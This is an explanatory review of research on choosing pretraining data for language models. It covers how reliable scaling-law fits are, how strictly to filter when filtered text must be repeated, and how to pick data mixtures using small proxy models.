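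In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues report that 59% of their fits across 299 combinations of training and test data had a floor below 0.1, which they call incompatible with theory. The share was 82% for fits with fewer than 30 trained models and 26% for those with more than 45. In the main paper's synthetic-data comparison, where models trained on up to 200 billion tokens, the floors are more plausible, at 1.41 to 1.53. Longer training probably helped, although those runs also used different data.

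Very short training runs may also have distorted the fitted curves. The smallest runs used 100 million tokens in batches of a million, so they lasted about 100 steps. Liu and Gore leave out models trained on too few tokens because the losses of those models don't yet follow the long-run curve. Ardalani and colleagues also used the same peak learning rate for every model size, which may have distorted the curves further.

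Their remedy pulls each floor towards a value estimated from word frequencies, which cuts the share of floors below 0.1 to 3.3%. The differences between recipes' exponents remain, which is decent evidence that filtering changes the shape of the curve. Even so, the typical uncertainty in a predicted loss is 16%. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.5, seven times the gap between the invented recipes at x = 1,000. The fits are therefore too uncertain to locate a crossing, though the curves may well have one.

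The formula itself adds another error. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted it to two large sets of training runs and then predicted models with both more parameters and more tokens. The average errors were 2.5% and 5.2%, and they rose to 9.8% and 14.6% when the fit used only the cheaper runs. Videau and colleagues blame the formula's assumption that parameters and tokens affect the loss independently. They propose

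L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which gives the old formula when k = 1. With the cheaper runs, this reduced the errors to 1.5% and 1.2%.

Some of the old formula's error might cancel when a team compares two recipes at the same size, but other conclusions clearly depend on which formula is used. Videau and colleagues found that even when the two formulas are fitted to the same runs, their best token-to-parameter ratios differ about 100-fold at the largest scales. Using the old formula, Ardalani and colleagues report a difference of up to 182-fold between recipes at the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Much of that difference could disappear with a better formula.

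Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of a reversal between models that were actually trained. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, they trained models of four sizes on nine datasets, with 300 billion tokens each. MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and instructions, ranked eighth of the nine datasets at 0.13 billion parameters and fourth at 1.7 billion. The conventional web datasets mostly kept their order.

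This crossing is real but narrower than the ranks suggest. At the larger size, MixtureVitae almost matched FineWeb-Edu on the average of 11 benchmarks because it did much better on two, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59. The ranking also uses accuracy, so it doesn't show that the losses crossed.

### Whether to fit curves or rank at one size

Ardalani and colleagues recommend ranking data recipes by fitted curves rather than by small experiments. In DataDecide, however, none of the eight curve-fitting methods chose better recipes for 1B-parameter models than ranking them at a single model size did. Both can be right, because scaling curves can cross even when small runs don't show where.

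Over DataDecide's 52-fold step in compute, a trailing recipe has limited room to overtake, and any pairs that do swap are probably close, which makes them the hardest for an uncertain curve to order. Over a 10,000-fold step or more, true reversals should be more common and matter more, so ignoring them becomes riskier. But the curves also become less certain over that distance. DataDecide checked its predictions against 1B models trained on every recipe, while the distant crossings in QualityPajama have no such check.

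Fitted curves are more reliable within the range of the trained models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports curves fitted to more than 500 models spanning a thousandfold range of compute. Throughout that range, a new selection method beat DCLM-Baseline and needed about half the compute to reach the same accuracy. Comparing the two at a single size would have given the same ranking, but it couldn't have shown that the lead lasted or how much compute the new method saved.

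If the fitted curves predict a crossing at a much larger scale, a team has good reason to run another experiment before switching recipes. It can first refit the curves without its largest runs and see whether they rank the recipes correctly at those sizes. It should also check that its smallest models are properly trained, since Nezhurina and colleagues warn that a weak small model makes a trend look steeper than it is. If the curves still predict a crossing, the team can train the two leading recipes once more at a size closer to the target. Ardalani and colleagues also recommend validation near the intended scale, and the evidence supports this more strongly than it supports ranking recipes by extrapolating far beyond the fitted sizes.

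## How strictly to filter when good data runs out

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the usual scaling formula counts repeated training tokens the same as fresh ones. In practice, each repeat helps a model less than the one before. After enough repeats the model overfits, meaning it memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

This matters most for filtering, because a strict filter leaves little text. A short proxy run never uses up that text, but a long target run has to repeat it. The strict filter can therefore perform best in every small-model comparison and still be the wrong choice for the target model, even if small and large models respond identically to fresh text.

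### Once in the proxy, twenty times in the target

Suppose a strict filter leaves a developer 200 billion tokens and a loose one leaves 4 trillion. The target model will have 200 billion parameters and train on 4 trillion tokens. For each filtered set, the developer trains a proxy model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens drawn at random from that set.

With either filter, the proxy trains on each document once. The target would also train once on each loosely filtered document, but it would have to train on the strictly filtered set twenty times. The proxies can show that good text beats mediocre text when neither is repeated. They don't test what the developer needs to know, which is whether training twenty times on 200 billion good tokens beats training once on 4 trillion mediocre ones.

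Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, estimate the value of repeats with a formula that they take from earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues. If a model makes r passes (epochs) over U different tokens, the equivalent number of fresh tokens is

D_eff = U × (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))).

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If r₁ is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, twenty are worth 11.8, and the value never exceeds 16 passes' worth. The strict set in the example then counts as about 2.4 trillion fresh tokens, so the strict filter is still better if one of its tokens is worth more than about 1.7 loosely filtered ones. If the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens instead, training would take 100 passes through the strict set or five through the loose one. Each strict token would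 then have to be worth more than about 5.6 loose ones for the strict filter to be better.

The formula levels off but never falls, so it leaves out the harm from overfitting. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that harm by fixing the number of training tokens and shrinking the set they came from. The loss of ordinary models rose slightly at eight passes over the data and sharply beyond 64.

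### The early evidence from image models

Goyal, Maini and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that the best filter depends on how long a model trains. They filtered 128 million image-caption pairs from the web to train CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. One popular filter, used to build the LAION dataset, keeps about 10% of such pairs.

When the model trained on 128 million samples in total, the filtered data beat the unfiltered data by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data did better. By then the model had gone through the filtered set more than 30 times but the full set fewer than four times.

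Goyal and colleagues then ranked the pairs by quality and fitted curves to predict ImageNet accuracy at different cut-offs. Keeping the top 10% was best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. In their formula, the benefit of a group of samples decays exponentially with each repeat. They used it to estimate that the best tenth of the data became less useful than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth after about four passes.

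The network stayed the same size in the comparison with LAION, so longer training alone reversed the result. But the exact reversal point may not apply to language models. CLIP training compares each image with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues warn that this might make the reversal come much later with a larger pool.

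Strict filters can also fail even when no data is repeated. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao reported in 2021 that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. Gao suggested that a quality score only roughly measures what developers want, so selecting too hard for it eventually does harm.

### Training on unfiltered web text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a language model trained with enough compute needs filtered data. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample is so small that even modest training runs have to repeat it.

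| Data | Share kept | Tokens left | Passes in a run of 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670M | 15 |
| Pages with common English words | 50.4% | 338M | 30 |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% | 304M | 33 |
| English pages | 28.2% | 189M | 53 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87M | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14M | 711 |

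They judged each dataset by the lowest loss achievable with any model size and training length. They tuned the weight decay, which limits overfitting, for every run and averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic text.

With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough passes, and it did so sooner for larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1B model trained on unfiltered text. For a model with 15 million parameters, unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. A team that used this model as its proxy would choose a filter no matter how long it trained the model.

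Because 14 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, slightly more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered text still gave better results with enough training.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the unfiltered sample. In one test, the junk was random strings of letters arranged like words. In the other, it was new web pages with their words shuffled, and there was up to eight times as much of this text as real text.

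Both kinds of junk hurt the 15-million-parameter model. The random strings hurt larger models much less, and the shuffled pages eventually helped them. At 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the largest gave better results than the clean sample after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn something from it.

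Some of the benefit may come from repeating the real text less. After 11 billion tokens, a model trained on the clean sample alone has gone through it about 16 times. A model trained on the same sample plus twice as much shuffled text has gone through the real pages only five or six times. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between what the model learns from shuffled pages and the protection they give against overfitting.

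The one drawback of the shuffled text was that the advantage disappeared on the first word of a document, because a model can't yet tell whether the document is shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. A linear model has to learn k tasks whose inputs never overlap, and some of the tasks are junk. Its rank r limits how many independent patterns it can represent. Its lowest possible error is

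error = σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise.

The σ² terms, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each of the ρ patterns in the data contributes. A model of rank r learns the r largest patterns and misses the rest. Suppose two useful patterns contribute 4 and 1, and a junk pattern contributes 2. A model of rank 2 learns the larger useful pattern and the junk but misses the smaller useful one, while a model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk does no harm.

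This explains why junk could crowd out useful text in a small model, which also has limited room for facts, and do no harm in a large one. But the calculation assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't explain why unfiltered text should be better than filtered text, an advantage that depends on the filtered text running out.

Junk text is also different from false text. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough pages giving the wrong capital of France would teach a model the wrong capital. They used a language model to check web pages related to exam questions on four subjects, and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring for those subjects, but the check covered only a small part of a very large archive.

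### The forecast of 10³⁰ operations

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny next to the 240 trillion in DCLM-Pool, the collection it came from. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, comparing just two datasets, unfiltered text and RefinedWeb. They looked for the point where unfiltered text gave a lower loss than the best RefinedWeb reached at any length of training.

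The 1B model crossed over after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. The 80M model crossed over on the smallest sample but not on the largest. More text therefore favours filtering unless the model also grows.

They extended this pattern to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both estimates put the crossover at about 10³⁰ operations.

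The two methods agree on compute but imply very different models. By the usual 6ND estimate, using 10³⁰ operations for four passes over 240 trillion tokens implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes. Both calculations also extrapolate from results on at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger.

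Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The forecast concerns runs of 10³⁰ operations, which is 2,000 times larger and ten times the size expected by 2030 in a projection they cite. If the forecast is right, developers still have good reason to filter for several years. The forecast also compares only RefinedWeb with no filter, and a filter in between, such as one that removes only the worst pages, could remain better than either.

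The small experiments look more dramatic because their data is scarcer. A 330M model with 670 million tokens of raw text has about two tokens per parameter, while a trillion-parameter model with all of DCLM-Pool would have 240.

### Lower loss doesn't always mean better answers

Mohri and colleagues measured success mainly by validation loss. They also tested three easy benchmarks and found roughly the same trends, but with much more noise. The choice of measure matters because a filter can improve benchmark accuracy while making the loss worse.

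Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that use a classifier to find web pages resembling a small, trusted collection. They trained 350M-parameter models on the selected pages, always keeping enough text to avoid repeating any during training. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC Easy generally rose, but the loss on the trusted collection usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the collections, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

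This happens because the classifier scores a page by how much more likely it is to come from the trusted collection than from the web at large. It therefore gives high scores to pages unlike ordinary web text, even if they aren't typical of the trusted collection. Models trained on those pages get better at the most distinctive part of the collection, which resembles the benchmarks, and worse at the rest.

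Even when training on unfiltered text gives the lowest loss on C4 or FineWeb-Edu, a model trained on filtered text could give better answers. Mohri and colleagues' benchmark results make this less likely, but they come from only three noisy tests and can't rule it out.

### Repeating good text at realistic budgets

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10²² operations. Models trained on the repeated DCLM-Baseline text had a higher average score across 22 tasks, both at this size and at smaller compute budgets.

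The result depended on weight decay. At the largest size, one pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550. Ten passes over a tenth as much text scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double that. The repeated text beat RefinedWeb only with the higher setting. A proxy that never repeats its data would not show that weight decay needed to change.

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, found the same in German, which has far less web text than English. They trained 350M-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Models trained on a strictly filtered set of 28 billion tokens, repeated 3.6 times, averaged 39.2% across six benchmarks, against 34.4% for models trained on fresh unfiltered text. The filtered set stayed ahead when they doubled the training to about seven passes. But repetition is worthwhile only if the filter has picked good text. Models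 trained on another filtered set, made by different researchers with a different classifier, averaged only 33.1% after 4.8 passes.

These findings are consistent with those of Mohri and colleagues. In the Fang and Aynetdinov studies, models saw the unfiltered or loosely filtered text only once, whereas Mohri and colleagues kept training until the models on both sides of the comparison had repeated their data many times. Fang and colleagues expect that if data became much scarcer than compute, repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times would work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline many times. Jha and colleagues found that 80M models did better with one pass over unfiltered text than with 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, and suspect that a moderately strict filter would beat both.

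In a single set of experiments, Sedova and colleagues found that the best cut-off became less strict as the number of training tokens grew. They mixed high-scoring pages with ordinary web text and varied the share of pages that counted as high-scoring. The top 5% gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% did better. At 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. Someone choosing a filter from a proxy run of 3 billion tokens would have picked one that was too strict for a run ten times as long.

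Looser filters aren't always better for larger models, though. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) studies pretrained models that were trained further on Portuguese text. Selecting educational pages helped a 7B model more consistently than a 1.1B one. The smaller model gained 0.7 points from the selection when compute was the limit and lost about as much when data was the limit. The researchers suggest that small models may lack the capacity to benefit fully from selective data, which is nearly the opposite of what Mohri and colleagues found.

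### Making a proxy repeat its data

A team can reproduce the target's repetition by shrinking the filtered sets in proportion to the training run. In the example at the start, the proxy trains on 1/200 as many tokens as the target, so the team would cut the strict set from 200 billion tokens to 1 billion and the loose set from 4 trillion to 20 billion. The proxy then goes through the strict set twenty times and the loose set once, as the target would, with no extra compute. The proxy also has 1/200 as many parameters, so the amount of unique text per parameter stays the same.

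Some evidence supports keeping these ratios fixed. By interpolation, the 1B model that Mohri and colleagues trained would need about four passes over a sample of 3 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. If the model had to grow in proportion to the text, compute would grow with the square of the amount of text, and the crossover for 240 trillion tokens would come at about 5 × 10²⁹ operations. This is close to their forecast, so the crossover seems to depend mostly on the ratios, at least within the range they tested.

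Aynetdinov and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same 3.6 passes. The strict filter led by 5.1 points, compared with 4.9 at 350 million parameters. The proxy would have predicted the larger model's gain almost exactly, though the larger model is less than three times its size.

Matching the number of passes isn't enough if the data contains hidden duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from a small crawl and 83% when they used 20 times as many files. If 83% of the documents are redundant, each distinct document appears about six times on average, so a model trained for ten passes sees it nearly 60 times. A small random sample loses most of these duplicates.

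To keep duplicates in the sample, Fang and colleagues suggest sampling whole groups of them together. They compared this method with ordinary random sampling by training 7B models on 138 billion tokens sampled from DCLM-Baseline each way. The model trained on the ordinary sample scored 44.4 on the 22 tasks, and the one trained on the sample that kept the duplicates scored 34.1. A proxy trained on the ordinary sample would make the full dataset look much better than it is.

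The proxy should also have the same kind of architecture as the target. Many recent large models use a mixture of experts, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. Jha and colleagues found that repeating data began to hurt such models at four passes, and that by 32 passes they did worse than ordinary models. The damage depended mainly on the total number of parameters, not the number used for each token. An ordinary proxy matched to the number of parameters the target uses per token would therefore make a strict filter look safer than it is.

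None of these projects used proxies with matched repetition to choose a filter and then trained a large model on data from both the chosen and rejected filters. Fang and colleagues trained the biggest models, which had 12.6 billion parameters, with about 1/26,000 of the compute of the largest runs. Mohri and colleagues left out mixtures of experts, synthetic data and any change in the data during training. Developers use all three, and each could change how many repeats a model tolerates or how much good text it has to repeat.

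## Data mixtures chosen on small models

Filtering strictness can be set with one threshold, but a data mixture needs a share for every domain, such as web pages, code and mathematics. With 24 domains, there are far too many possible mixtures to try them all, even on small models. Developers therefore train proxies on a sample of mixtures and fit a formula to predict the results of the others. This can fail if the formula predicts the small models' results badly, or if the mixture that suits small models doesn't suit the large one.

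### How the search works

*Olmix* describes a procedure that many recent methods share. Suppose a developer has sorted its web pages into 24 topics.

1. The developer draws random mixtures, usually from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of shares that add up to one. Olmix centres the distribution on the natural proportions, meaning each topic's share of the available tokens.
2. It trains a proxy model on each mixture and scores it. Olmix uses bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and general question answering.
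3. It fits a formula for each task: predicted bits per byte = c + exp(a₁p₁ + … + a₂₄p₂₄). The p's are the topics' shares, and c and the a's are fitted constants.
4. It finds the shares with the best average prediction.
5. It trains the target model on that mixture.

The formula has 25 constants, so the developer needs at least 25 proxies. In Olmix's tests, about three times as many (75) were enough, and the number needed grew in proportion to the number of topics. Each proxy had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Training all 75 takes about 7% of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter target on 100 billion tokens.

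The fourth step must also limit repetition in the target run. If a topic has Nⱼ tokens and the target model trains on R tokens, Olmix caps the topic's share at 4Nⱼ/R, so that the run uses each document at most four times. A topic with 1 billion tokens can then make up at most 4% of a 100-billion-token run.

### DoReMi, RegMix and the assumption behind them

An early method, DoReMi (2023), used far fewer proxies. As *FastMix* (2026) summarises it, DoReMi trains a small model, adjusts the domain weights according to that model's relative losses, and reuses the final weights for the large model. In effect, this gives more weight to domains on which the proxy does relatively poorly. The proxy had 280 million parameters. *Domain2Vec* (Zhang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute at 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for 22 datasets, nearly as much as for all 75 Olmix proxies. *AutoScale* (Kang,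 Sun and colleagues, 2024) says that later researchers found DoReMi's gains unstable, partly because its objective doesn't match the measures developers use to judge the finished model.

RegMix (2024) trained 512 proxy models, nominally with 1 million parameters each, on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. It then fitted a regression to the results, used it to predict the losses for a large pool of simulated mixtures, and chose the one with the lowest predicted loss.

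RegMix depends on rank invariance, the assumption that the ranking of data mixtures stays the same as models and training runs grow. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) find in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that methods like DoReMi rely on the same assumption.

### Small models usually rank mixtures correctly

Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether data mixtures rank the same at different model sizes. They mixed C4 with Knowledge Pile, another text collection, in six proportions from 0% to 100%, and trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on each mixture. Across 20 validation sets, the rankings at the two sizes had a Spearman correlation of 0.974.

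That is very high, but the mixtures are spaced 20 percentage points apart, so their ranking can stay the same even if the optimum changes. For example, if the loss depends only on how far a mixture is from the best one, the six mixtures have the same order whether the best share of C4 is 41% or 49%. The test also has only two sources and includes the extremes of using one source alone, which are often easy to rank.

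Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, re-analysed RegMix's public results, which cover many more sources. A regression fitted to the 512 proxy models predicted the ranking of 64 random mixtures at 1 billion parameters with a Spearman correlation of 0.96, and ordered 93% of the pairs correctly. A plain weighted sum of the 17 domains' shares reached 0.88. Adding terms for pairs of domains raised this to 0.975, mostly because sources such as arXiv papers and code were more useful in combination with web text than the weighted sum suggested.

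RegMix's "1M" proxy models were probably larger than stated. According to *Olmix*, RegMix's code shows that they had closer to 15 million parameters. *Olmix* also reports that models with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with 1B targets, while models with 15 million or more reached about 0.89. The two sets of results therefore agree better than they seem to, and a team that used RegMix's stated size would get a much worse proxy.

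Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, tested whether a data mixture chosen using larger proxies, with 8B parameters, would work for a 16B model. They studied mid-training, a later stage of training that uses more carefully chosen data. They trained one copy of an 8B model on each of four kinds of data, then averaged the copies' parameters in different proportions instead of training a proxy on every mixture. They used the proportions with the best benchmark scores as the data shares for the 16B model, which did better than one trained on a mixture that the company's data team had tuned by hand.

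This is weaker evidence of transfer than the sizes suggest. Both models are mixtures of experts that use 1.4 billion parameters for each token, so they differ only in total size, by a factor of two. The experiment also doesn't show whether a search on the 16B model would have found a better mixture. *MergeMix* reports a rank correlation of 0.92, but this is between averaged models and trained ones, so it doesn't measure transfer from small models to large ones.

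### A law with one best mixture and a law with many

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed two formulas that express the disagreement about rank invariance precisely. Both extend the Chinchilla formula, with N parameters, D training tokens and a share hᵢ for each domain i. The additive law is

L = E + 1/(Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The mixture shares appear only in the second term, and model size and token count appear only in the last two. Changing the mixture therefore changes the loss by the same amount at every scale. The effect carries over in the strict sense, keeping its size as well as its direction, so the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one.

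The joint law lets the mixture affect the last two terms as well:

L = E + 1/(Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + Aʰ/N^α + Bʰ/D^β,

where Aʰ = (Σ Cᵢᴬhᵢ)^γᴬ and Bʰ = (Σ Cᵢᴮhᵢ)^γᴮ. With k domains, the additive law has 5 + 2k constants and the joint law has 5 + 4k.

This invented example has two domains, encyclopedic text with share h and mathematics with share 1 − h. E is 1.5, and the mixture term is 1/(√h + √(1 − h)), which is lowest at h = 50%. Data is unlimited, so the last term disappears. The target has 1,000 times as many parameters as the proxy, so with α = 1/3 its parameter term is a tenth as large. Under the additive law, that term is 0.70 for the proxy and 0.07 for the target. Under the joint law, it is 0.60 + 0.30h for the proxy and 0.06 + 0.03h for the target, because encyclopedic text is harder for a small model to absorb.

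| Share of encyclopedic text | Additive, proxy | Additive, target | Joint, proxy | Joint, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.991 | 2.361 | 2.921 | 2.354 |
| 20% | 2.945 | 2.315 | **2.905** | 2.311 |
| 30% | 2.922 | 2.292 | 2.912 | 2.291 |
| 40% | 2.911 | 2.281 | 2.931 | 2.283 |
| 50% | **2.907** | **2.277** | 2.957 | **2.282** |
| 60% | 2.911 | 2.281 | 2.991 | 2.289 |

Under the additive law, 50% is best at both sizes. Under the joint law, the proxy does best near 20%, because the penalty for encyclopedic text outweighs the benefit of a balanced mixture. That penalty is ten times smaller in the target. Using the proxy's best mixture for the target would give a loss of 2.311 instead of 2.282.

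In the joint example, the best share rises from about 21% for the proxy to 46% for the target, but it would be only 50% for an infinitely large model. If the joint law is right, a mixture should carry over more easily between two fairly large models than from a tiny model to a large one.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of the seven domains in SlimPajama. They then predicted the losses of 3B and 7B models. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true loss.

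| Text used to measure loss | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| StackExchange | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| CommonCrawl | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Books | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| GitHub | 1.17 | 2.51 |
| arXiv | 2.09 | 1.62 |
| Wikipedia | 4.45 | 2.09 |

The additive law predicted better on five of the seven domains, but the joint law had the lower average error, 1.30% against 1.39%. That lead comes entirely from Wikipedia, and without that domain the additive law averages 0.89% and the joint law 1.17%. The joint law also had a lower average error for models trained on images and text together (0.58% against 0.62%) and for vision models (2.21% against 2.55%).

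These results don't settle whether the best mixture changes with model size. At a loss of 2.3, an error of 1.3% is about 0.03, as large as the increase in loss from choosing the wrong mixture in the example. Shukor and colleagues also checked the predictions on only four mixtures at 3B and one at 7B, so the 7B check can test the predicted loss but not the ranking of mixtures.

In the image-and-text experiments, the two laws recommended mixtures that performed about equally well, even for models of up to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that any change in the best mixture with scale had little effect on performance in those experiments. But Shukor and colleagues assumed that no domain ever runs out of text, and running out is one of the main reasons the best mixture would change.

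### Longer training changes the best proportions

Kang and colleagues kept the model at 774 million parameters and changed only the number of training tokens. They searched for the best mixture of seven domains at 0.3 billion tokens and again at 1.2 billion, then trained the model on each mixture at both token counts. Each mixture did better than the other at the token count it was chosen for.

At 1.2 billion tokens, the mixture chosen at 0.3 billion had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 27.09, against 26.97 for the mixture from the longer run. The difference in loss is only 0.004, which could be noise. Equal shares gave 28.11, so the mixture from the shorter run achieved about 90% of the other's improvement over equal shares.

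A simple model of diminishing returns explains why the best mixture might keep changing as training runs get longer. Suppose domain i contributes βᵢNᵢ^(−γᵢ) to the loss when the language model trains on Nᵢ tokens from that domain. In the best mixture, one more token reduces the loss equally in every domain, since otherwise moving tokens between domains would lower the loss. If γ is 0.5 for encyclopedic text and 0.2 for web pages, a run with ten times as much encyclopedic text needs about 18 times as many web pages to keep the mixture optimal. If an even split is best in a short run, the best mixture in a run about 14 times as long is therefore 36% encyclopedic text and 64% web pages.

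Kang and colleagues found that Wikipedia and scientific papers were most useful in short runs, while C4 and CommonCrawl gained importance in longer ones. They extended this trend to 3 billion tokens, where their mixture had an average perplexity of 21.1, compared with 21.7 for both DoReMi and RegMix. But their search method also differed from those two, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjusting for scale.

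When a good source is small, the best mixture can shift much more between proxy and target. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from well-rated Wikipedia articles, with web pages from FineWeb. They varied WikiText's share in steps of 5 percentage points and measured loss on other WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share in runs with 1/16 of the target's tokens differed by 85 percentage points from the best share in full runs. The proxy and target models were the same size, so the error came entirely from the shorter training.

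With the same share of WikiText, the full run repeats the data sixteen times as often as the proxy run. Zhou and colleagues reduced the error from 85 points to 10 by matching the number of repeats in the proxy run to the full run, the remedy suggested earlier for strict filters. In this case, they tested the remedy against full-length runs.

Matching the repeats didn't help at every size. With a 30M model, it raised the error from 25 points to 55. A team can also run two short experiments without matched repeats and extrapolate the trend. For the 1.17B model, this was off by 9 points, about as accurate as the single matched run, but each sweep setting used 19% of the target's tokens instead of 6%.

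### Larger models may want a different mixture

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, treat a model's parameters as a limited capacity that training divides among different kinds of text. They trained small, medium and large models on a fixed mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. The improvement from the small model to the large one was 2.4 times the improvement from small to medium for mathematics, but 4.3 times for knowledge. Larger models therefore don't expand the capacity for each kind of text by the same proportion.

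Their law for the validation loss is

L = C + Σ Kᵢ / (wᵢ^αᵢ M^βᵢ),

where M is the model size and wᵢ is the share of a hidden component of the text, such as factual recall or reasoning. Each component has its own exponent βᵢ, so the best mixture can keep moving as models grow. For example, take two components with equal K and α = 0.5, where β is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other. If an even split is best at one size, the component with the lower β should get 72% in a model 1,000 times larger and 86% in one a million times larger. Under the joint law of Shukor and colleagues, by contrast, the best mixture eventually settles.

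Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters and used 150 million of them per token. In the mixtures they derived from it, the share of knowledge text grew with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code shrank. Small models may not learn rarer facts at all, which could explain this shift and is discussed in the next section.

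They then trained a target model with 55 billion parameters, of which it uses 1.2 billion per token. This is a much more demanding test than most mixture searches get.

| How the mixture was chosen | Weighted average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Trying many recipes directly on the target | 0.496 |
| Search on small models, ignoring size | 0.514 |
| Laws of Shukor and colleagues | 0.526 |
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 |

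Even the search that ignored size beat the hand-designed mixture, achieving half of the total improvement. The capacity-aware method added the other half, but the two methods differ in more than their treatment of size, because the search that ignored size followed DoReMi. That search also scored lower on MATH, a set of competition problems (0.336 against 0.372). If its only problem had been too much mathematics in its mixture, one would expect a higher score there.

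### Why high rank correlations can hide a poor choice

Random mixtures vary widely, like the dissimilar datasets discussed earlier, so a high correlation across all the mixtures may not hold among the strong candidates left at the end of a search.

In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of ranking. They trained reference models on 96 random mixtures for 50 billion tokens each and compared them with models trained for much shorter periods. The correlations below are averages over general, coding and mathematics benchmarks.

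| Tokens per proxy | Rank correlation, all 96 mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 12 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |

With 12 billion tokens, the correlation is 0.82 overall but drops to 0.57 among the mixtures a developer would seriously consider. Some of the drop is expected, because correlations usually weaken when the range of values is narrower.

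Li, Zhao and colleagues also say that searches with tiny proxies often fail on mathematics and code because the proxies are much less capable than the target. In their own tests with 2 billion tokens, however, the correlation over all the mixtures was 0.85 for mathematics and 0.60 for code, but only 0.12 for general benchmarks. Among the best quarter of mixtures, the correlation for mathematics fell to −0.20, so short runs could be used to rule out bad mixtures for mathematics but not to pick the best of the good ones. These proxies differed from the references in training length, so the results provide little evidence about very small models. *Olmix* avoids part of the problem of weak proxies by scoring the likelihood of written solutions instead of accuracy.

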